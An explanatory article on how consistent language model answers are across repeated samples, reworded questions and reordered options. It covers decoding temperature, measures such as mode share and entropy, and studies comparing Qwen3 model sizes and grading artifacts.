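# Consistency of language model answers across samples and paraphrases as models scale

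## What it means for a language model to agree with itself

A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. When a user asks a model the same question several times, the answers can differ, sometimes only in phrasing and sometimes in substance. A model's consistency is the degree to which its answers stay the same when the user repeats a question, rewords it, or reorders the answer options, none of which should affect the answer. Researchers have measured consistency in earnest since about 2021, and much of their work examines how it changes as developers make models larger and train them further.

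Consistency matters to anyone who needs to know in advance what a model will do. A company that tests a model once and gets a good answer wants its customers to get the same answer. But a consistent model can give the same wrong answer every time, and its answers can still be hard to predict for someone who has never seen them, so the terms need careful definition before the results can be interpreted.

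### How a prompt becomes an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. A sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Two runs of the same prompt can draw different tokens at any step, and the model then continues from two different texts.

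A setting called temperature controls how much chance there is in the draw. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at $T = 1$ three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At $T = 0.5$ these become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and at $T = 2$ they become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. As $T$ approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 1. "Temperature zero" usually means taking the most likely token every time, which engineers also call greedy decoding. Many systems also use nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold, such as 0.9.

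How often a model agrees with itself depends on the decoding settings as well as the model. Lowering the temperature raises agreement, so a comparison of two models means little unless both ran at the same setting. Greedy decoding also hides differences in how probable the chosen answer was. A model with a probability of 0.98 on answer A and a model with 0.34 on A and 0.33 on each of two rivals will both answer A every time.

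The probabilities come from training. A base model has learned only to predict text, and post-training is everything developers do to it afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses to example prompts. In preference tuning, it learns from comparisons of responses. One form, RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it. Another form, DPO (direct preference optimization), skips the reward model and, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) summarizes it, trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), the reward comes from a program that checks whether the model's answer is right.

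The Allen Institute for AI's open models went through these stages in the order supervised fine-tuning, DPO, RLVR. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) also released the intermediate versions in *Olmo 3*, so outsiders can measure how each stage changes a model's answers. The order can vary. Among the open models listed in *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5 8B had reinforcement learning before DPO, and one version of OLMo 3 7B went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Because training for reward tends to concentrate probability on fewer answers, describing a model only as "post-trained" is too vague for most questions about consistency.

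### Asking again, rewording and reordering

Repeat agreement is how often a model gives the same answer across repeated runs of the same prompt. Rewording agreement is how often it gives the same answer to paraphrases of the same question. Order agreement is how often it picks the same option in a multiple-choice question when the options are in a different order, judged by the option's content rather than its letter.

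A model can have one of repeat, rewording and order agreement without the others. A model that always picks the first option listed has perfect repeat and rewording agreement but terrible order agreement. Greedy decoding makes repeat agreement close to perfect by construction, but the most likely answer can still differ between two wordings because they are different inputs. Rewording agreement can also be higher than repeat agreement when the two are measured at different temperatures. For example, a model that gives A a probability of 0.4 and B and C 0.3 each under every wording has perfect rewording agreement at temperature 0 and poor repeat agreement at temperature 1.

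Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, measured repeats and rewordings side by side. They gave four models 102 to 150 questions from each of three benchmarks, in seven equivalent wordings, with five samples per wording at temperature 0.7. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, two samples of the same wording from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, and two answers to different wordings differed 17.2% of the time. Different wordings disagreed clearly more than repeats in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was a model that got about 1% of the questions right and so had little correctness to vary. (At temperature zero repeats still differed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, because of randomness in the software that serves the models.)

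The direction of this result follows from arithmetic. Suppose the model answers one wording correctly with probability $p$ and another with probability $q$. Two samples of the same wording differ in correctness with probability $2p(1-p)$ or $2q(1-q)$, and one sample of each differs with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. The cross-wording figure exceeds the average of the two same-wording figures by exactly $(p-q)^2$, which is never negative. So at a fixed sampling setting, and apart from sampling noise, agreement across wordings can't exceed the average agreement across repeats of the same wording. Faghih and colleagues add the size of the gap, which is 10.6 points for Qwen-3 8B. This corresponds to a large typical difference, about a third, between the chance of success under one wording and under another. The true disagreement is probably larger still, because a score that records only correctness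 counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

Rewording seems to reduce consistency less on open-ended requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) drew 20 responses per prompt from 42 models and found an average similarity of 0.821 among responses to the same prompt and 0.781 between responses to a prompt and responses to its paraphrases. However, a similarity score is a looser measure of agreement than a count of equal answers, because two similar responses can still contradict each other.

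Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) measured order agreement in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*. They ran models from four families at temperature zero and computed, for each question, the share of prompt variants that gave the most common answer. This share averaged 0.913 when they paraphrased the instruction and 0.407 when they reordered the options. Some of this gap may come from the scoring. When the researchers replaced the option letters with other symbols, they mapped the symbols back to the original options. For reordered options, they mention only tracking the correct answer, and half of their datasets ask for opinions and have no correct answer. A model that kept choosing the same option after its letter changed might therefore have been counted as inconsistent. The especially low figure of 0.328 on the opinion questions would fit this explanation, but also real instability.

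### Three measures and the limit on prediction

Suppose a researcher asks a model the same multiple-choice question ten times, and it answers A seven times, B twice and C once. There are three common ways to measure how consistent these answers are.

Mode share is the fraction of answers that match the most common answer, here 0.7. *LUMOS* (2026) computes it over eleven answers per question, ten sampled at temperature 1 and one greedy. The greedy answer is usually also the most common one, so including it slightly raises the mode share.

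Pairwise agreement is the chance that two answers drawn from these frequencies are the same. It is the sum of the squared frequencies:

$$\sum_i p_i^2 = 0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.54$$

Many papers use a formula that leaves out the comparison of each sample with itself. Of the 90 ordered pairs of distinct samples in the example, 44 match, which gives 0.49. If 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are the model's true probabilities, 0.54 is the correct figure. If they are frequencies observed in ten runs, 0.49 is the better estimate of how often two further runs would agree. With hundreds of samples, the difference is negligible.

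Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread, and it is zero when one answer is certain:

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i = 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332 \approx 1.16 \text{ bits}$$

Some papers use the natural logarithm, which gives the same quantity in nats (0.80 here), so entropies from different papers are not always comparable as printed.

The measures usually move together, but they don't have to:

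| Ten answers | Mode share | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 1.16 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.77 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The third row is more consistent than the fourth by mode share, but less consistent by the other two measures. A paper that reports only one of these measures can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from a paper that reports a different one.

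Mode share is the highest accuracy anyone can achieve in predicting the model's next answer without foreseeing the random draw. Suppose someone knows the model's answer frequencies exactly and guesses answer $i$ with probability $g_i$. She is right with probability $\sum_i g_i p_i$, which is a weighted average of the frequencies and so cannot exceed the largest of them. In the example, she does best by always guessing A, which is right 70% of the time. Pairwise agreement is the success rate of someone who runs the prompt once and predicts that the next run will give the same answer, which is roughly what a hurried tester does. In the example, that person is right 54% of the time.

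Mode share sets only an upper limit on how accurately someone can predict a model's answer. Even if a model has a mode share of 1 on every question, someone who has not seen its answers may predict them wrongly. The limit also applies only to one exact prompt. If a model always answers A to one wording of a question and always answers B to another, its mode share is 1 on each, but a predictor who knows only what the question means, and finds both wordings equally likely, can expect an accuracy of at most 0.5.

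### Different words, same answer

All of these measures need a rule for when two answers are the same. This is trivial for letters but harder for sentences. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates the problem by asking for the capital of France. Suppose a model replies "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the strings is 0.94 nats. Grouping the two replies that mean Paris gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats, because most of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing.

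To group replies by meaning at scale, Kuhn and colleagues sample several replies and use a smaller model to test whether each of two replies implies the other, given the question. They put replies that imply each other in one cluster and compute the entropy over clusters. They checked the smaller model against 300 hand-labelled cases, and it was right on 92.7% of them for one dataset and 95.5% for the other. Errors of this kind affect any measure of agreement between free-form answers.

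Studies of training often report token entropy instead of answer entropy, since the model computes token probabilities anyway. The two are only loosely related. The text of a reply determines its answer, so answer entropy cannot exceed the entropy over whole replies, which is the expected sum of the entropies at each token. But answer entropy can fall almost anywhere below that bound. If a reply has 200 tokens, of which 199 are certain and one is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", the average token entropy is 0.005 bits and the answer entropy is one bit. Or a model might work through a sum in dozens of differently worded ways and reach the same total each time, in which case the answer entropy is zero despite considerable token entropy. So a fall in token entropy is not by itself evidence that a model's answers have become less varied.

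### Agreement and correctness

None of the measures depends on whether the answer is right. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia on every run has a mode share of 1 and an accuracy of zero. But high accuracy does imply high consistency, since a model that gets a question right 90% of the time must have a mode share of at least 0.9. When a larger model agrees with itself more, part of the reason may be that it knows more of the answers.

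Low variation between runs does not show that a model's answers are correct. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran three recent models five times over a full question set, and the standard deviation of the total score was between 0.1 and 0.58 percentage points. According to the paper, such stable models can still be systematically wrong, for example by misreading restrictive wording. A stable total is also weaker evidence of consistency than agreement on each question across runs, because a model can miss different questions each time and still get the same total.

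*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) gave the first formal definition of consistency under paraphrase and stated that it does not require correct answers. The study tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which fill in a blank in a sentence rather than generate replies. The researchers wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, so that "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" should both be completed with the same network. They counted how often two patterns gave the same top answer from a list of candidates. No sampling was involved, so the score measures only agreement across rewordings. The best model, BERT-large, reached 61.1%, with 92% on capitals and 44% on owners. The large version of each model did somewhat better than the base version (for RoBERTa, 56.3% against 52.1%).

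A language model can give consistent answers that are wrong, and training it for consistency can make it less accurate. Elazar and colleagues' baseline, which always gave the most common answer for a relation, was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. In one of their examples, BERT-large wrongly named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger under all three wordings. When they trained BERT-base for consistency without the ordinary language-modelling objective, agreement rose from 58.2% to 80.8% while accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. In models without such training, consistency and accuracy were positively correlated, with coefficients between 0.67 and 0.82 depending on the model.

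The next step was to free-form answers. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, put 3,962 paraphrases of the 817 TruthfulQA questions to OPT, a family of open base models. They scored agreement with classifiers that judge whether two answers are paraphrases of each other or whether one entails the other. Under greedy decoding the results, in percent, were:

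| OPT model | Agreement (paraphrase) | Agreement (entailment) | Truthfulness (word overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M parameters | 27.7 | 26.1 | 40.0 |
| 350M | 17.1 | 18.0 | 41.6 |
| 1.3B | 30.6 | 23.6 | 36.5 |
| 2.7B | 37.6 | 27.4 | 35.2 |

Raj and colleagues conclude that larger models agree with themselves more while answering less truthfully. That could happen if larger models learn popular falsehoods more firmly, but the evidence that they agree with themselves more is thin. The 350M model agrees with itself least, and the largest model scores barely higher than the smallest on the entailment measure, which matched human judgments of consistency best (a correlation of 0.70, against 0.52 for the paraphrase measure). GPT-3 scored far higher, at 62.2% on the paraphrase measure for a sample of 100 questions, but OpenAI had tuned that version on instructions, so size is not the only difference.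 Decoding had a much clearer effect than size. With nucleus sampling, the 2.7B model's paraphrase agreement fell from 37.6% to 14.2%.

A follow-up study, *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), added larger and post-trained models, and the decline in truthfulness reversed among them. Agreement across paraphrases was 53.9% for OpenAI's text-davinci-003 but 20.7% for Llama 2 13B, less than for an OPT model with a tenth of the parameters. All eight models agreed with themselves more when asked the identical question at a range of temperatures than when asked paraphrases, with text-davinci-003 reaching 82.1% in the temperature test. Repeating a question at a fixed setting is the simplest test, but it got less attention in these years. In September 2025, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* still described the work on it as very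 limited.

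## Rewording the question: small and large models of one family compared

Ideally, a test of whether size makes a model more consistent would compare models that differ in little else. Most comparisons instead set one developer's small model against another's large one. Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, comes closer to the ideal, with versions of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests these six models and seven others on reworded questions.

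The questions came from four benchmarks: SimpleQA (obscure facts), TruthfulQA, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems in words) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, with a hint each time about structure or tone. The researchers discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the two questions asked for the same thing, and a smaller classifier checked that each entailed the other. All models answered with deterministic decoding, so sampling noise plays almost no part. For the factual benchmarks, a panel of four judge models labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. The maths benchmarks have only two labels, correct and incorrect. (How much of such disagreement comes from the scoring is a dispute of its own.)

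Five people checked about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the filters on 98.0% of the TruthfulQA pairs but only 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs. GSM8K questions had 8.4 paraphrases on average, so if 7.6% of paraphrases are faulty and the faults are independent, about half of the questions have at least one faulty paraphrase. A measure that a single answer can change is therefore less reliable for GSM8K than one based on a majority of answers.

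The paper's mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the label for the original wording differs from the most common label across wordings. The rate of conflicting sets is the share of questions whose wordings produce at least two different labels, so one differing label is enough. Faghih and colleagues also report how often a model is right under at least one wording and how often it is right under all of them.

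### Six sizes of Qwen3

Without long reasoning, the six models scored as follows, in percent:

| Qwen3 size | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K mismatch | GSM8K conflicting sets | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA mismatch | SimpleQA conflicting sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 62.7 | 17.7 | 47.6 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| 1.7B | 83.1 | 11.4 | 31.7 | 1.1 | 21.8 | 47.2 |
| 4B | 90.8 | 5.7 | 23.1 | 1.7 | 20.3 | 43.1 |
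| 8B | 93.2 | 4.8 | 20.8 | 3.0 | 16.3 | 35.6 |
| 14B | 94.6 | 3.3 | 17.2 | 5.0 | 16.3 | 38.5 |
| 32B | 94.2 | 4.1 | 16.5 | 4.2 | 15.0 | 35.5 |

On GSM8K, the larger models are clearly more consistent. Faulty paraphrases don't explain the trend, because the mismatch rate still fell from 18.8% at 0.6B to 2.9% at 32B when the researchers kept only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. Between the same two sizes, it fell from 21.9% to 13.7% on TruthfulQA and from 23.3% to 6.2% on MATH-500. On all three benchmarks, the 14B model had a slightly lower mismatch rate than the 32B model.

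Average accuracy shows little of these differences. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 1.7B's label changed on 23.1% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out, so it scored 16.9% both on the original wordings and by majority vote.

The two extreme accuracies show where the disagreement is concentrated. On TruthfulQA the 0.6B model was right under at least one wording on 43.1% of questions and under all wordings on 8.5%, a gap of 35 points. The gap was 46 points at 4B (63.0% against 16.9%) and 31 points at 32B (75.5% against 44.1%). It's widest for a model of middling accuracy because a question the model never gets right adds nothing to the gap, and neither does one it always gets right. (For the maths benchmarks the paper gives two conflicting figures for accuracy under all wordings, such as 22.2% and 46.1% for the 0.6B model on GSM8K.)

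### When a model knows almost nothing

On SimpleQA, by contrast, the rate of conflicting sets rises from 8% at 0.6B to 47% at 1.7B, then gradually falls to 35%. Another table in the paper implies higher rates, about 16%, 61% and 49%, but they also rise and then fall.

Part of the explanation is that two independent answers to a question differ in correctness with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer. This probability is zero when the model is always wrong or always right, and highest at $p = 0.5$. As a model learns to answer a question, this agreement in correctness can therefore fall before it rises.

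On SimpleQA, however, even the 32B model is right only 4% of the time, so correctness hardly varies at any size. The labels differ mainly in whether the model attempts an answer. The 0.6B model made no attempt on 96% of the paraphrases, so it nearly always got the same label. The 1.7B model made no attempt on 69% and gave a wrong answer on 30%, and its conflicts are mostly between these two labels. The SimpleQA column therefore reflects how consistently a model declines to answer more than how consistently it recalls facts.

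Grouping all wrong answers as "incorrect" also treats different wrong answers as agreement. On the maths benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues compared the numerical answers as well as their correctness. Llama-3 8B was consistently wrong on MATH-500, but its answers varied with the wording. On average, the most common correctness label covered 91.7% of the wordings of a question, while the most common number covered only 60.0%.

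Correctness labels miss changes from one wrong answer to another, which are most common in small models. On GSM8K, rewording a question changed whether Qwen3 0.6B was correct 23% of the time and changed its numerical answer 42% of the time. For the 32B model, the figures were 9% and 11%. Comparing only correctness therefore understates how much more consistent the larger model is.

One can also calculate how often a model repeats its mistakes. With accuracy $p$ and disagreement in correctness $m$, two answers are both wrong with probability $(1-p) - m/2$, which is 0.302 for the 0.6B model. They are different wrong numbers with probability 0.42 − 0.23 = 0.19, so when both answers were wrong, they differed about 63% of the time. The figure is 48% for the 1.7B model, 36% for the 4B model and roughly 30% for the 32B model, though the last is imprecise because of rounding. When both answers are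 wrong, larger models seem more likely to repeat the same mistake. Some of these may not be mistakes at all, since a faulty paraphrase or an error in the answer key would also lead a good model to the same "wrong" number.

### The same question in other families

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, compared sizes within three families on multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wordings, and each wording appeared with its options in eight different orders. Choi computed the accuracy for each wording and took the standard deviation across the three. The paper reports the negative base-2 logarithm of the average, so a higher score means more consistency. Converted back into standard deviations, where lower is better, the scores are:

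| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | General knowledge: deviation | Maths: accuracy | Maths: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.781 | 0.220 | 0.738 | 0.264 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.869 | 0.107 | 0.863 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.882 | 0.104 | 0.934 | 0.074 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.697 | 0.158 | 0.344 | 0.151 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.855 | 0.115 | 0.899 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.802 | 0.139 | 0.942 | 0.045 |
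| Qwen3 30B | 0.866 | 0.114 | 0.935 | 0.061 |

The large improvement from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B is partly a result of how Choi selected the questions. Choi kept only those that the 8B model answered correctly in every option order for one or two of the three wordings. The 8B model was therefore bound to look inconsistent, and almost any other model would look better. This selection affects the Mistral and Qwen3 results less. In maths, the 4B Qwen3 model is both more consistent and slightly more accurate than the 30B one. Choi suggests that the small model benefited from distillation, or training on the outputs of a stronger model. That weakens any comparison within the Qwen3 family, because the models differ in training as well as size.

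In a broader survey, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models the questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in the original wording and five paraphrases. On average, a model chose the same option under all six wordings for 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Among models above 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent (a correlation of 0.79), while among smaller models the more accurate ones tended to be less consistent (−0.51).

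Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat an answer because they barely understand the question, but they say this doesn't explain why the models whose answers change least are also wrong most often. A simple explanation is that some models may pick the same option number every time. In the accuracy table, the six lowest-scoring models, from five different developers, have almost identical scores on every benchmark (about 0.22 on one, 0.25 on the next and 0.23 on the third, for example), as they would if each of them did this. Such a model would have perfect rewording agreement and chance accuracy, and a handful of them could produce much of the negative correlation.

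The positive correlation also needs careful interpretation, because each data point is one model on one benchmark. A benchmark that is hard and confusing for every model raises the correlation even if the models are equally consistent.

### Agreement at equal accuracy

On GSM8K, small and large models with similar accuracy are roughly equally consistent across paraphrases, as would be expected if larger models are consistent only because more questions are easy for them. Qwen3 1.7B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 answered 77% to 80% of the paraphrases correctly. Given two wordings of the same question, they got one right and the other wrong 14% to 16% of the time. For Qwen3 4B and Qwen-2.5 7B, which both answered about 85% correctly, this happened 12% and 11% of the time, respectively.

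The six Qwen3 models allow a more systematic test. Suppose a model's labels fell on questions at random, at the rates actually observed. For Qwen3 0.6B on GSM8K, which was right on 58.3% of the paraphrases, two wordings would then disagree with probability 2 × 0.583 × 0.417 = 0.486. The observed figure is 0.23, so the agreement above chance is

$$1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}} = 1 - \frac{0.23}{0.486} = 0.53$$

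A score of 1 means that rewording never changes the label, and 0 means that the label depends no more on the question than chance would have it. Calculated from the averages that Faghih and colleagues published, with three labels for the factual benchmarks, the scores are:

| Qwen3 size | GSM8K | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1.7B | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
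| 4B | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 8B | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 14B | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 32B | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The GSM8K column is flat because the fall in disagreement, from 0.23 to 0.09 as the models grew, is almost exactly what the rise in accuracy predicts. On the factual benchmarks, the larger models' answers are more consistent than their label frequencies predict, and most of this gain appears by 8B. Accounting for label frequencies moves the 0.6B model from the most consistent on SimpleQA to the least, because its labels had very little room to vary. The MATH-500 scores are erratic, as expected with only about 140 questions.

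The flat column could still hide a real gain. Every Qwen3 model from 4B up loses five or six points of accuracy on GSM8K when the questions are reworded. If 5% of the paraphrases were broken, they would produce a disagreement of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.095, which would account for all the disagreement that remains at 32B. Broken paraphrases affect the mismatch rate less, and the same correction gives a rate of 0.63 at 0.6B, 0.72 at 14B and 0.67 at 32B. There may therefore be some gain on GSM8K, but it is small.

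A more basic objection to comparing models at equal accuracy is that it may also remove the effect being studied. If a larger model is better at retrieving facts that a smaller one knows but retrieves only under some wordings, its accuracy rises because it is more consistent, and holding accuracy fixed hides that improvement. Faghih and colleagues favour this view of the models' knowledge. They argue that a correct free-form answer is unlikely to be luck, so a model that is right under one wording must have the knowledge. Results on TruthfulQA fit this view, as the 4B model's 63.0% under at least one wording nearly equals the 14B model's 62.6% on the original wording.

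Their own attempt to recover this knowledge gives weaker support. They had models write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it. Qwen3 8B's correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, but its wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3%. The main effect was that the model guessed more, since it got about 5% of the questions it attempted right with or without the paraphrases.

Training can change consistency without raising accuracy. Choi fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to restate each question and check its choice against the paraphrase. On maths questions, the deviation between wordings fell from 0.264 to 0.201, while accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Mistral 7B instead became more accurate and slightly less consistent. The fine-tuned models also ran with a prompt that asked for a paraphrase, so the training may not account for all of these changes.

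### What long reasoning adds

Qwen3 models can write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Faghih and colleagues tested all six with this mode on and off. Turning it on lowered the mismatch rate at every size on GSM8K, MATH-500 and TruthfulQA. The 1.7B model's rate fell from 11.9% to 1.6% on MATH-500, and the 8B model's fell from 15.7% to 8.0% on TruthfulQA. Accuracy generally rose as well. On GSM8K, agreement above chance stayed between 0.51 and 0.57 with reasoning on, so there too consistency improved about as much as the gain in accuracy would predict.

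Reasoning raised the mismatch rate at four of the six sizes on SimpleQA, where it can't supply a missing fact. The 0.6B model's rate rose from 9.1% to 28.4% because, with reasoning, it attempted about half of the questions and was nearly always wrong. The comparisons don't cover quite the same questions. For the 32B model, the SimpleQA results include 1,024 questions without reasoning and 840 with it. Consistency across wordings also fell, by about 7%, when Lunardi and colleagues prompted models to reason step by step, sampled five chains and took a majority vote. Their models were mostly ordinary chat models, and some could not follow the method reliably.

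Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, offer a theory of why longer reasoning should help. They treat reasoning as $K$ steps, each of which takes in the question and the result of the previous step. A change of size $\|\delta\|$ in the question's internal representation adds at most $C\|\delta\|$ to the difference at each step, and a fraction $\gamma < 1$ of the earlier difference carries over. After $K$ steps the difference is at most

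$$\left(A\gamma^K + \frac{C}{1-\gamma}(1-\gamma^K)\right)\|\delta\|$$

where $A\|\delta\|$ is the largest difference after the first step. The paper concludes that more steps reduce the effect of wording but never eliminate it. The first claim doesn't follow. Both versions of the question start from the same blank state, so $A$ can't exceed $C$, and the bound then grows with $K$ toward $C/(1-\gamma)$. Nor does an upper bound above zero prove that some effect must remain.

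Wang and colleagues kept each question the same but varied the instruction prompt, then measured the normalized entropy of the answers, which they call output fluctuation. It fell as the number of reasoning steps rose, then levelled off within 16 steps. But they pooled results from all their models, and the models that support long reasoning were also the most accurate, so the fall may partly reflect differences between models rather than the number of steps.

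Their closest comparison at a fixed size is between Llama-3.1-8B and a version named after DeepSeek's reasoning model R1:

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: fluctuation | R1 version: accuracy (%) | R1 version: fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.8 | 0.366 | 64.8 | 0.158 |
| MMLU-Pro | 41.0 | 0.350 | 44.8 | 0.292 |
| GPQA | 26.6 | 0.467 | 28.5 | 0.371 |

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fluctuation fell by a fifth while accuracy rose by only two points, so the gain in accuracy can't account for much of the change. The R1 version is a distilled model that was trained on R1's written reasoning but did not go through R1's reinforcement learning, so the comparison provides little evidence about how reinforcement learning affects consistency. Wang and colleagues also generated the prompts separately for each model, so some of the difference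 may come from the prompts.

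## Rewording the question: surveys across developers and the dispute over measurement

Before anyone compared the six sizes of Qwen3, researchers had reported that small changes to a prompt could move a model's score by tens of points. Most of them kept the question fixed and changed the template around it, which includes the instruction, the labels on the answer options, and the reply format. Researchers have since disputed how much of the change in scores came from the models and how much from the programs that graded their answers.

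### The early findings

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. The prompts were few-shot, meaning they included some solved examples before the question. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. This was the study's most extreme case, but sensitivity to formatting remained in larger models, with more examples, and after instruction tuning. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so a test with one fixed format can favour a model by accident.

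Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) found in *State of What Art?* that paraphrasing instructions changed both models' scores and their rankings. The study covered more than 6.5 million instances, 20 models and 39 tasks, according to Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). Mizrahi and colleagues recommend averaging scores over many instructions to measure robustness, and comparing models using each one's best prompt when choosing a model for a product.

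In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote ten paraphrases for each of a set of open-ended requests. An evaluator estimated how likely each reply was to beat a reference reply. Cao and colleagues took the best and worst scores among the eleven wordings of each request, then averaged each across requests, so the best and worst wordings could differ from one request to the next. By Sadrieh's account, Llama-2-70B-chat's worst score averaged 9.4% and its best averaged 45 points higher.

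The gap between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of wordings tried, and it includes any noise in the scores. For eleven draws from a normal distribution, the expected gap is about 3.2 standard deviations. Sadrieh reports a standard deviation of 0.156 across wordings for the 70B model, which would produce a gap of about 50 points. The 45-point gap is therefore roughly what ordinary variation of that size would produce, even without an unusually bad prompt.

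### Right answers marked wrong

If a model answers "Fifty years" and the answer key has "50 years", a grader that measures word overlap gives a score of 0.5 because only one of the two words matches, as Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flaw or Artifact?* If another template leads the same model to write "50 years", it gets full marks for the same answer.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. Many researchers use log-likelihood scoring, which ignores the model's reply and counts the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. One of Hua and colleagues' templates tells the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice. A model that follows this instruction will start with "I", so the probability of each letter as the next token may reveal little about its choice.

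To measure the effect, Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each benchmark and greedy decoding. They graded the replies in the usual ways, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade them again using the question and the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Guessing among four options would give 25%. When Gemini graded the replies, average accuracy was 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point.

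Model rankings also became steadier. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, which is 1 when every template puts the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated:

| Benchmark | Models | Usual grading | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

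The ranking on GPQA is still unstable with the language-model judge, though four models are too few to conclude much. On MATH, the usual grader already recognizes equivalent expressions, and it did as well as the judge. A grader therefore needs to recognize equivalent answers, but it doesn't have to be a language model.

When Hua and colleagues scored Llama-2-7B-Chat with the judge instead of rigid matching, its standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, so newer models alone don't explain the lower variation. This casts doubt on the largest early figures, which came from LLaMA-2-13B, a model of the same generation. But Hua and colleagues did not rerun Sclar and colleagues' formats, and rigid matching can't explain the results of Cao and colleagues, whose evaluator compared whole replies.

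Their templates are also a mild test. For SimpleQA, none of the 12 changes the question; 11 put a sentence of encouragement before it, and the twelfth adds nothing. Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves and still found that correctness often changed when a panel of models judged the answers.

### Steady averages, changing answers

Hua and colleagues had three students grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The figure was 88% on SimpleQA and 52% on GPQA. They present this as evidence that templates hardly matter, which is fair for average accuracy. But for the other 27% of questions, whether the model was right depended on the template. Gemma-2's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely changed across templates, yet its correctness changed on 14% of the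 sampled questions.

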